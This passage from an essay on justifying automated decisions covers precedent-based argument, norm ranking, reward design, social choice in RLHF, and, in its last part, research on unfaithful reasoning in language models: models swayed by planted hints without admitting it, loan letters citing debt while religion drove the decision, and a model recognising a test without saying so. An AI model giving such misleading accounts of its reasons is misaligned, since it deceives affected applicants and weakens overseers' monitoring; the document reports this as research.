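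The applicant now knows which rule to dispute and which fact to check. But the bank's last answer is weak. Suppose she pays 900 euros a month on her debts and used to earn 1,800, a ratio of 50 percent. If she now earns 2,100, the ratio is about 43 percent and the same standard permits the loan. Equal treatment requires the bank to measure everyone's income the same way, but the bank could do that with either past or current income. It needs another reason to use past income, such as evidence that people often lose new jobs within months.

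In another example from the paper, the bank relies on experts who say that people with more than two recent defaults are likely to default again. The applicant answers that a short illness caused her defaults and that she has paid on time since. The bank concedes that the generalisation may not fit her and offers a review. Evidence about a person can overturn a prediction about them, but a legal limit may apply even to someone who would certainly repay. The bank therefore has to say whether it is relying on a prediction or a legal limit.

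A norm can justify an outcome it did not help produce, as with the hospital's reasons for Tom's place in the kidney queue. If the applicant's ratio is 50 percent, the 45 percent rule justifies the refusal whatever the bank's model calculated, but the bank could then have refused her without the model. If her ratio is 30 percent and the model still refuses her, the rule does not support the refusal, because it only excludes some applicants and does not determine which of the others should get a loan. Banks use models mainly for the applicants whom such rules leave undecided.

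### A stronger claim should not do worse

Past decisions can help with those cases. In common law systems, courts follow earlier rulings, a practice known as *stare decisis*. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, studies an influential model of this practice. Under the model, a court that decided an earlier case for one side must decide a new case for the same side if the new case is at least as strong for that side.

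To apply this to welfare, one first has to specify whether each factor counts for or against support. Suppose that a lower income and more children both count for it.

| Claim | Monthly income | Children | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier claim A | 1,200 | 2 | Granted |
| New claim | 1,000 | 3 | To be decided |

The new claimant has a lower income and more children than claimant A, so the office should grant the claim. Nobody has to decide how many euros of income one child is worth. Without that decision, however, many cases remain open. A claimant with an income of 1,000 and one child has a lower income than claimant A but also fewer children, so claim A does not determine the outcome.

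Now suppose the office also once refused claim B, from someone with an income of 900 and three children. The new claimant has the same number of children and a higher income, so her claim is weaker than claim B. The decision on claim A requires the office to grant her support, but the decision on claim B requires it to refuse.

This can happen only if the earlier decisions already conflict. If the new claim is at least as strong as a granted one, and a refused claim is at least as strong as the new one, then the refused claim is at least as strong as the granted one. Claimant B was indeed poorer than claimant A and had more children. The office may have made a mistake, or claimant B may have had savings missing from the record.

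### Arguing from precedents about a black box

Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma turned this idea into a method for justifying a black-box model's yes-or-no predictions. It treats the model's training data as precedents and stages an argument between a proponent and an opponent of the prediction. Suppose a model grants support to a claimant with an income of 1,300 and four children:

1. The proponent cites claim A, which the office granted.
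2. The opponent objects that the new claimant has a higher income than claimant A.
3. The proponent replies that two additional children compensate for this.
4. The opponent cites a claim that the office refused, from someone with an income of 1,250 and three children.
5. The proponent answers that, once the children make up for the income, claim A covers the new claimant.

If the proponent can answer every objection, the program presents the exchange as a justification.

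In the original method, the proponent may also reply that a difference doesn't matter, without naming anything that compensates for it, so the proponent can always win. Under this method, claim A could justify granting support to a childless person with an income of 5,000, and claim B could justify refusing the same person. Boixel and Endriss proved that one normative basis cannot justify two results for the same election, but this method has no such guarantee.

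The existence of a justification is therefore no evidence that the model was right. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, describe the aim more modestly as presenting the assumptions under which someone could justify the decision. This can be useful because an official who reads the assumption that neither an income of 5,000 nor the lack of children matters will probably reject both the assumption and the decision.

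### How often precedents conflict

Peters, Bex and Prakken measured conflicts in six sets of records by calculating the share of cases one would have to delete to remove every conflict. The share was zero for online payment fraud, 3 percent for admissions to a master's programme, 17 percent for US Supreme Court decisions and 21 percent for data on whether convicted offenders reoffended.

They score each precedent's "authoritativeness" instead of deleting cases, and use the score to choose which precedents to cite. One version divides the number of cases that support a precedent by the number that support or oppose it. Suppose the office also granted two claims from people with an income of 1,100, one with two children and one with three. Claim A then has three supporters, counting itself, and one opponent, claim B, so its score is 3/4. Claim B has one supporter, itself, and three opponents,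 so its score is 1/4. Another version gives higher scores to precedents with more supporters in the whole set of records.

Combining the two almost eliminated citations that would force the opposite outcome. These citations fell from 62,600 to 16 in the Supreme Court data and from 492,176 to zero in the reoffending data. But the conflicts remain in the records, and a refused claimant would want to know about them. In *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025) develop explanations for a theory of precedent that allows such conflicts.

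*An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) later used the precedents themselves to make the decision. To dismiss a difference, the proponent now had to name something that outweighed it. The method then tried to justify each of the two possible outcomes. The table gives percentages for the version of the method, out of two, that performed better on most datasets, and compares it with a random forest, a standard black-box model.

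| Data | Only one outcome justified | Both justified | Accuracy when only one is justified | Random forest on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's admissions | 86 | 12 | 93 | 94 |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 71 | 16 | 82 | 82 |
| Whether a terrorist attack was a suicide attack | 76 | 12 | 98 | 99 |
| Reoffending | 14 | 86 | 75 | 71 |

When the precedents supported only one prediction, the method was about as accurate as the black box. But for 86 percent of the offenders, it could justify both predictions, and it then predicted the more common outcome. Its accuracy over all offenders was 67 percent, compared with 66 percent for always predicting that outcome. A court that used such a method should at least tell defendants when the method could also have justified the opposite prediction.

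The justifications were at most three levels deep, while the decision trees used for comparison had up to 35 levels. Some justifications were still unreadable, such as one in the reoffending data with 1,093 branches. Peters, Bex and Prakken have not yet tested whether people understand the justifications.

### When a past decision is a reason

A method based on precedents gives a claimant an argument, even if it copies past grants and refusals just as a network trained on past elections copies the winners. If the office supported someone with a higher income and fewer children than she has, it has to explain why it refuses her. It could justify the refusal by a change in the law, for example, but not by a high rate of agreement with past decisions.

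An operator can use the same argument to check a black-box model without examining its internals. 6,000 past decisions give about 18 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. Each pair in which the model refused the stronger claim and granted the weaker one is a possible complaint. Passing the check would not show that the decisions were right, because a model that refuses everyone also passes.

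The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the earlier decision has some authority. Court procedures help provide it, since judges hear both sides and give reasons, and higher courts can overturn them. A clerk's refusal may have none of these safeguards. It can still bind the office in a weaker sense, because an office that stands by one decision should treat a stronger claim at least as well. If the office now thinks the earlier decision was wrong, it should say so instead of repeating it.

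A decision does not gain authority as a precedent because many similar cases agree with it. If an office wrongly refused a hundred similar families, each refusal would support the others, and a correct grant would look like an outlier. Several of the datasets contain no decisions. A record that someone reoffended is evidence about the risk that similar people pose, but it is not a ruling that anyone has to follow.

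The problem is worse when a model's earlier predictions serve as the precedents. Peters, Bex and Prakken also tried this because the training data may be secret or lost. They see it as a way to keep the justifications closer to what the model learned. But their model was right only 77 percent of the time, so nearly a quarter of its predictions would become false precedents. The new precedents also conflicted with one another less than the original records did, probably because the model misclassified exceptional cases. An office that relied on such precedents could lose the record of exceptions that a claimant might want to cite.

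The other assumption is that each factor counts in the stated direction. Peters, Bex and Prakken set the directions from correlations in the data. If past officials had been prejudiced against large families, the method would treat that prejudice as a principle. More children would count against support, and the new claimant with three children would no longer have a stronger claim than claimant A. In the later experiments, Peters, Bex and Prakken also let one group of factors outweigh another if its total SHAP importance in a black-box model was more than three times as large. But the people who make or defend the welfare policy should decide whether three children outweigh an additional 100 euros of income.

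### Stating the norms and their priority

Offices often have written rules as well as precedents, and a justification can use both. In *Arguments based on domain rules in prediction justifications*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2024) add arguments about whether familiar rules apply to a case. Rules can conflict too, so a system that argues from them needs a way to decide which takes priority.

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, present a system for explaining normative reasoning to designers of self-driving cars. It uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which, for example, an obligatory action may not be left undone. The designers write norms specifying what is obligatory or permitted under given conditions, link them to legal or ethical principles, and rank the principles.

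In their example, Roger is the only passenger in a self-driving car, and a hypothetical future law gives sole passengers the responsibilities of a driver. The system reasons as follows:

1. Roger is the only passenger, so he has a driver's responsibilities. Drivers must be sober, so Roger must be sober.
2. Roger is also a passenger, and passengers are permitted not to be sober.
3. He cannot be obliged to be sober and also permitted not to be, so the two arguments conflict.
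4. The principle that drivers must be able to control the car ranks above the principle that passengers do not bear a driver's responsibility. Roger must therefore be sober.

The system's reply lists the norm about sole passengers, the norm about drivers and the principle behind the norm about drivers. By definition, a reply also ranks the principles it lists. But this reply lists only one principle, so it omits both the norm on Roger's side and the reason that norm did not prevail. Yu and Lu themselves say that a legal explanation should give reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

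For someone who has lost a claim, the most important part of a justification may be why one norm took priority over another. Suppose a welfare office must support low-income families but also refuse late claims. A mother who applied a week late already knows there was a deadline. She needs to hear why the deadline takes priority over her family's need.

As with voting axioms, an operator could check a learned system's decisions against such norms. The result depends on the ranking. Yu and Lu rank the lives of citizens above life in general, and life above property, and they defend this order by appealing to legal intuition. Under this ranking, the car must protect Roger before his dog. If software replaced Roger as the driver, it would count as property, and the car would have to protect the dog before the software. Writing the ranking down lets people notice such consequences and object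 to them.

### Keeping reasons separate in a reward

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, do not normally keep the reasons for and against an action separate. Suppose a welfare office trains an agent to choose which claims to investigate. The agent gains 5 points for finding a large overpayment and loses 2 for distressing an innocent family. An investigation that does both earns 3 points, the same as one that finds a smaller overpayment worth 3 points and distresses nobody. The total does not show the reason against the first investigation.

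Knoks and Slavkovik make this point about rewards in general. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, and they differ in kind, so we should not expect a single number to represent them. They examine designs that try to combine a task with moral constraints. In one, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent learned one strategy from demonstrations of the desired behaviour and another from the game's points, and another component chose between them at each step. The rewards learned from the demonstrations gave eating ghosts a strong negative weight of about -0.97, but they also included the ordinary aims of the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the design has no separate moral standard for judging whether an action is right.

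Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead give the agent a separate reward for each value and rank the values. The agent does as well as it can on the highest-ranked value, then on the next, and so on. Its developers could therefore report which value led the agent to choose one action over another, and people could dispute that value's place in the ranking.

The weakness of this design is that the ranking never changes. In an example that Knoks and Slavkovik take from Peter Singer, you can save a drowning child only by breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner. The child's welfare clearly matters more here, but a serious promise could matter more than a trivial benefit to a child. Yu and Lu's ranked principles have the same problem unless designers write separate norms for such situations. Knoks and Slavkovik also point to a few designs that work with normative reasons directly, including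 one that estimates how much each reason weighs, though someone would still have to defend those weights.

### What rejected French applicants are told

French university admissions show how far a real institution can be from giving such reasons. Tajouri and colleagues assess these admissions using four models of justification based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of action. The communicative model also draws on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning its audience's agreement.

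| Model | Basis of the justification | What the authorities offer | What applicants find missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sound science and engineering | A better matching algorithm than the old platform's | Advice on where to apply |
| Norm-oriented | Compliance with a norm | Compliance with the law | Recognition that good students deserve their chosen course |
| Expressive | Values that the recipient shares | Efficient matching of preferences and places | Personal contact and recognition of merit |
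| Communicative | An exchange of arguments | Mostly standard replies | A chance to argue their case |

Tajouri and colleagues conclude that attempts to justify rejections on the Parcoursup platform largely fail under all four models, and they see most promise in a real exchange of arguments.

A conversation with every applicant would take a lot of staff time. A single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons, and at 15 minutes each, 1,000 replies would take 250 hours. Universities may instead prepare replies in advance with their legal staff. One head of a psychology department admitted that choosing by grades instead of motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". That may well be the motivating reason for the criterion, but it would hardly persuade a rejected applicant.

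Even a full conversation would not satisfy everyone. Popular courses have more good candidates than places, so no selection method can give every good student their first choice. An applicant's refusal to accept the result is therefore weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

The more serious failure is that universities sometimes conceal the real criterion. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie on appeals against admissions decisions, which reports that regulations forbid selecting master's students by their grades, but that the director of one law programme said selection worked this way in practice. The platform for master's admissions records a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory" and the level of those admitted as "excellent". This resembles a reason but omits what the applicant was satisfactory at.

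A student with a very respectable record applied for a master's degree in notarial law and was rejected. She wanted to become a notary and had done internships in the profession, but she felt that the university had ignored both. If the department had published its criteria, she could have asked whether it had admitted anyone who was weaker on all of them. And if grades were the only criterion, she could have challenged the department for relying on them alone.

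## Language models trained on many people's preferences

The developers of a chatbot decide how it will answer millions of people, whereas a welfare office decides one claim at a time. Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a language model to give answers like the preferred ones. When people disagree, one model cannot follow all their preferences, so the developers are making a collective decision. In effect, they apply a voting rule, though An and Du note that developers often do not examine it as one.

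### From comparisons to answers

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

1. People see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number called its reward.
3. They train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

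The second step relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the chance that a person prefers answer x to answer y:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>r(y) - r(x)</sup>)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen over the other, and a response whose reward is one point higher has a 73 percent chance. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

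Suppose three people rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If everyone compares every pair, *b* wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, *a* wins 6 and *c* wins 2. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for *a*, 0.31 for *b* and -1.24 for *c*.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 78% |
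| *b* over *c* | 100% | 82% |

No rewards could match all three results. Under the formula, if *a* usually beats *b* and *b* always beats *c*, then *a* must always beat *c*, but two people prefer *c* to *a*. The best compromise ranks *b* above *a*, even though the majority prefers *a*.

Further training can magnify this small difference. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e<sup>s × r</sup>, where r is the reward and s is how strongly the training favours high rewards. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, then with s = 1 the trained model would give *b* 51 percent of the time and *a* 38 percent. With s = 10, it would give *b* more than 95 percent of the time, although three of the five people put *a* first.

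### Why the reward model follows Borda

An answer's Borda points are the number of comparisons it wins, so *b* is also the Borda winner. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this always happens under three assumptions: the developers have unlimited comparisons, they sample all pairs equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any number. The main idea is short:

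1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. In the table, the predictions for *a* are 42 and 78 percent, which add up to the same 120 as its actual 60 and 60.
2. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total.
3. It therefore has more actual wins, which means more Borda points.

Developers could defend *b* by pointing out that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank *a* last. Halpern and colleagues also note that Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. But developers who say only that their model "learned what people prefer" have not given these reasons.

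Developers may be using another rule without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many first reduce the choices on each pair to a single majority label. This looks like data cleaning, but it makes the reward model follow Copeland's rule. The winner changes to *a*, which wins both of its contests by three to two.

The rewards also depend on which answers the developers choose to compare. If they had collected comparisons of only *a* and *b*, *a* would have the higher reward. Suppose *c* is a reworded version of *b* that everyone finds slightly clumsier. Adding *c* puts *b* ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, and proved that near-copies then have little effect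 on the rewards. Their proof assumes that people are almost evenly divided between nearly identical answers, so it does not cover this example, where everyone prefers *b* to *c*.

People who compare answers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three supporters of *a* claim to prefer *c* to *b*, then *a* wins 6 comparisons, *c* wins 5 and *b* wins 4.

### Evidence about quality or votes

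Many developers would reply that people who compare answers are measuring quality rather than voting. On this view, each comparison is a fallible measurement of the difference in quality between two answers, and the reward model estimates quality from many such measurements. Fairness to each person is then no more relevant than fairness to each thermometer when several readings are averaged. If people are judging which of two programs runs correctly, for example, the majority has no claim to get its way when it is wrong.

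A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues supports this reply. Suppose each answer has an average value across people, and individual judgements differ from it by independent random amounts with the same distribution for every answer. Then, except for some unusual distributions, the learned rewards rank the answers by average value. Borda is a sensible estimator in this case, and the epistemic standard behind Condorcet's jury theorem seems more relevant than most axioms.

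The assumption fails when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of its users are from richer families and each lose 1 point of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent each gain 20 points, mentioning it adds 3.2 points on average. But 80 percent of the comparisons would favour the answer that leaves it out. If the poorer students gained only 1 point each, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.6 points, and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot in general reveal which answers have the higher average value.

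Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make a different objection in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. People can disagree about an answer because they have different values, and then there may be no common quality to estimate. Developers can partly test for this. If 5,000 people chose in the same proportions as the five in the example, chance could not explain why the Bradley-Terry predictions were so far off. Asking the same people again would show whether they were making random mistakes or held stable opinions.

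Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way to detect such disagreement in data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. This figure was 3.7 percent with the harmlessness data alone and 52.4 percent with the helpfulness data alone. The researchers then trained a model on both halves to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the figure from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. But judging answers by their worst likely score gives extra weight to the people who object most, and developers would need to justify that weighting too.

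The reply therefore holds for some prompts but not others, and the same reward model usually handles both. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it. Even if the comparisons are only evidence of quality, developers still have to decide whose judgement counts as evidence.

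### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

With an unrestricted reward model, Borda would at least guarantee Pareto, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward. Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate rewards from features of the answers. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest kind, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that for a broad family of training objectives, including the Bradley-Terry one, the best-fitting weights can violate Pareto. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the published proof contains a wrong value, which can be corrected.

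A small version of their construction shows what goes wrong. Each answer has two features. Two thirds of the people score each answer by the sum of its features, and one third score it by the negative of its first feature. Everyone compares every pair of answers.

| Answer | Features | Score for two thirds | Score for one third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 1 | 3 | -2 | 0.87 |
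| *b* | 1, 1 | 2 | -1 | 0.54 |
| *c* | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | -0.01, 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.01 | -0.0007 |

Everyone prefers *d* to *c*, but *c* gets the higher reward. The best-fitting weights, about 0.33 and 0.22, mostly reflect the five comparisons on which people disagree. The answers in those comparisons have very different features, so the weights strongly affect the predictions. The features of *c* and *d* are so similar that changing the weights barely changes the prediction for that pair, and the pair therefore has almost no influence on the fit.

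Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that training gives less weight to kinds of comparison that are rare in the data. Training could therefore reverse a clear and unanimous preference because developers seldom asked about it, which may matter more than a reversal between two nearly identical answers.

Ge and colleagues also require majority consistency. If a majority agrees with some ranking on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce that ranking, the reward model should produce it. In the example, that ranking is *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, so the learned rewards violate this principle too.

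Ge and colleagues' repair, "leximax Copeland subject to PO", fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that wins the most majority contests, among those that some weighted sum can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. They prove that this satisfies both principles. The proof assumes that each person's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, which ensures that some weighted sum respects every unanimous preference. The method also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which answer the majority prefers in each pair. Developers normally have only a few comparisons per person, so they would have to estimate both.

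A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto violations remain possible with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width above one if their parameters are suitably bounded. Each proof constructs a bad case for a given type of model, so it does not show that the much larger reward models behind today's chatbots often reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under further assumptions, weighted sums satisfy Pareto if the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, though majority consistency can still fail.

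Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. Only the weighted sum can score new answers, so they also look for weights that reverse fewer unanimous and majority preferences without corrections, even if the corrections then have to be larger. On data from a deliberation experiment, these weights produced 16.12 percent fewer violations than Bradley-Terry training. Developers who used them could claim fewer violations, but could not guarantee that the axioms would always be satisfied.

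### How much average welfare can be lost

One could give up the axioms and defend a chatbot by how well it serves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how good that defence can be. They measure a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the achievable average value.

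They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with that person's own values multiplied by a number β. At β = 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. They also consider one prompt at a time and let the number of people grow without limit. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

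(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>-β</sup>) / (1 - e<sup>-β</sup>)

At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so even the best method may deliver only two fifths of the possible value. For example, suppose 2.5 percent of people value answer *a* at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values *a* at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group chooses *a* almost every time and the large group slightly prefers the other answers, so every comparison comes out very close to 50-50. If the group sizes were adjusted slightly to make every comparison exactly 50-50, nobody could tell from the data that *a* is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other answer.

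Standard training has a weaker guarantee. Without the penalty for departing from the original model, its distortion is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve an answer *c* that the original model hardly ever gives. The rewards of *a* and *b* then depend mainly on how often people prefer each of them to *c*, and a tiny group that loves *b* can raise *b*'s reward above *a*'s even if *a* is worth far more on average. The penalty keeps the trained model from giving *c* often, so it gives *b* instead.

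A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound with or without the penalty. It looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in most comparisons on average. In the five-person example, it always gives *a*. If three people rank the answers *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, so that the majority preferences form a cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time.

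These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence about the average value that current chatbots deliver. The average can also be good while one group is served badly. If 80 percent of users always choose the answer without the Pell Grant, a model trained with Nash learning never mentions the grant. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) therefore lets the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. The method achieves the optimal bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

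The chatbot would then tell low-income students about the grant, if it knew which students had low incomes. Someone still has to decide which groups to list, and Brodkey and colleagues take the list as given.

### Drafting statements with a representation guarantee

Some collective questions do not need a single answer. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to summarise many people's opinions in a few statements, and a voting procedure to make the selection proportional. Every possible statement is a candidate, including those nobody has written yet, whereas ordinary voting requires a fixed list of candidates.

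The procedure asks the language model for two things. It has to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and it has to write the statement that best suits a large enough part of a group. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The model writes a statement that at least 20 of the people would rate as highly as possible.
2. The procedure assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and removes them from the group.
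3. It repeats this with the remaining people until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies an axiom they call balanced justified representation. Under this axiom, 20 people can object that the selection is unfair if they could name a statement that all of them would rate, say, "excellent" or higher, but each has been assigned one they rate below that. The axiom also stops small groups from getting too much space in the summary. For example, if nine of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a summary with one statement for each view would make the two look equally common.

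The proof assumes that the language model answers both requests perfectly. If it overlooks a statement that 20 people would have loved, the selection can violate the axiom without anyone noticing. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for imperfect answers. The larger the model's errors, the larger a neglected group may be and the worse the statements assigned to its members may suit them. For example, the guarantee might rule out complaints only from groups of 40, and only if their assigned statements fall more than one rating level short. An operator can run the procedure without knowing the size of the errors, but would have to measure them to tell people which complaints it rules out.

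Fish and colleagues tested the original procedure on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked another 100 residents how well the statements captured their views. After the researchers matched each statement to a group of 20, 84 of the 100 said that theirs represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The ratings came from people whose opinions the model had not seen, so they are good evidence that the statements covered the range of views. They do not rule out that some group of 20 could have had a better statement. Boehmer and colleagues later tested their version with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on drug reviews and an online deliberation about city improvements. Their version beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality in all four tests.

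*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method of its kind so far with a provable guarantee of representation. It compares the method with the Habermas Machine, which produces a single consensus statement for a group. That system also uses a voting rule to choose among its drafts, and participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. A single statement is more useful to a group that has to act together, because five statements can contradict one another. The five statements on abortion describe what people think, but a legislature would still have to choose a policy and defend it to those who disagree.

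## Reasons written by language models

A welfare office could have a language model read a claimant's file, decide the claim and write the letter to the claimant. The model can attach a fluent reason to every decision with almost no extra work, whereas deriving a decision from axioms or precedents requires a separate search, and sometimes no derivation exists.

Suppose the letter says the office refused the claim because the claimant's income is above the limit. She may want to know whether her income really affected the decision and whether the office treats others with that income the same way. She may also wonder whether the model could have written an equally good letter granting the claim.

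### Hints that change the answer

Most leading language models now write out intermediate steps, a text known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by planting a hint:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and picks B.
2. The researchers ask again with a hint that favours C, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now picks C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
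4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced experiments of this kind in 2023 and found that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39 percent.

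In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of its changed answers, the lowest share of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 percent, the highest.

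These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models, but the choice of method could change how the models in between rank.

Another of Young's results matters more to claimants, who would normally get only the final letter and not the chain of thought. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, though final answers may also leave it out because they are shorter.

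A stated reason can also be unfaithful because it has no effect on the decision. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. The answers depended on the chains of thought far more in some tasks than in others. The welfare office could run a similar check by lowering the claimant's income in the file. If the model refuses the claim however low the income is, the letter gives a false account of the refusal.

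Chains of thought may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Young's figures come from older models and may be too optimistic for these newer ones.

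Researchers can also look for unstated influences inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the numbers. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

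### Two loan applications that differ in one sentence

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on files like those an institution handles, rather than on exam questions with planted hints. The models decided which job applicants to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. A program wrote two versions of each file that differed in one attribute. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in at most 30 percent of the pairs where its decision changed.

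Claude Sonnet 4 received a pair of loan applications with identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, writing that the debt was too high relative to income, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither response mentioned religion. Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

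The debt may still have mattered, since the model might have approved both applications if the debt had been lower. But it was the same in both, so it cannot explain why only one applicant got the loan.

In hiring, the unstated influences shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Two models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect a bias and leave open whether it is improper. A bank might be able to defend a preference for formal writing, but applicants cannot dispute it if the bank never tells them about it.

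The method tests only attributes that a language model proposes, and a rewritten file may differ in more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate attributes because of such unintended differences. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes, the method detected 85 percent of these preferences.

It is also lenient because it counts an attribute as cited when a response dismisses it as "not a factor", even if the attribute changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unstated influences partly because it often mentions demographic details, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. If such a detail did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant would mislead the applicant more than not mentioning it.

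### Applying the stated reason to other cases

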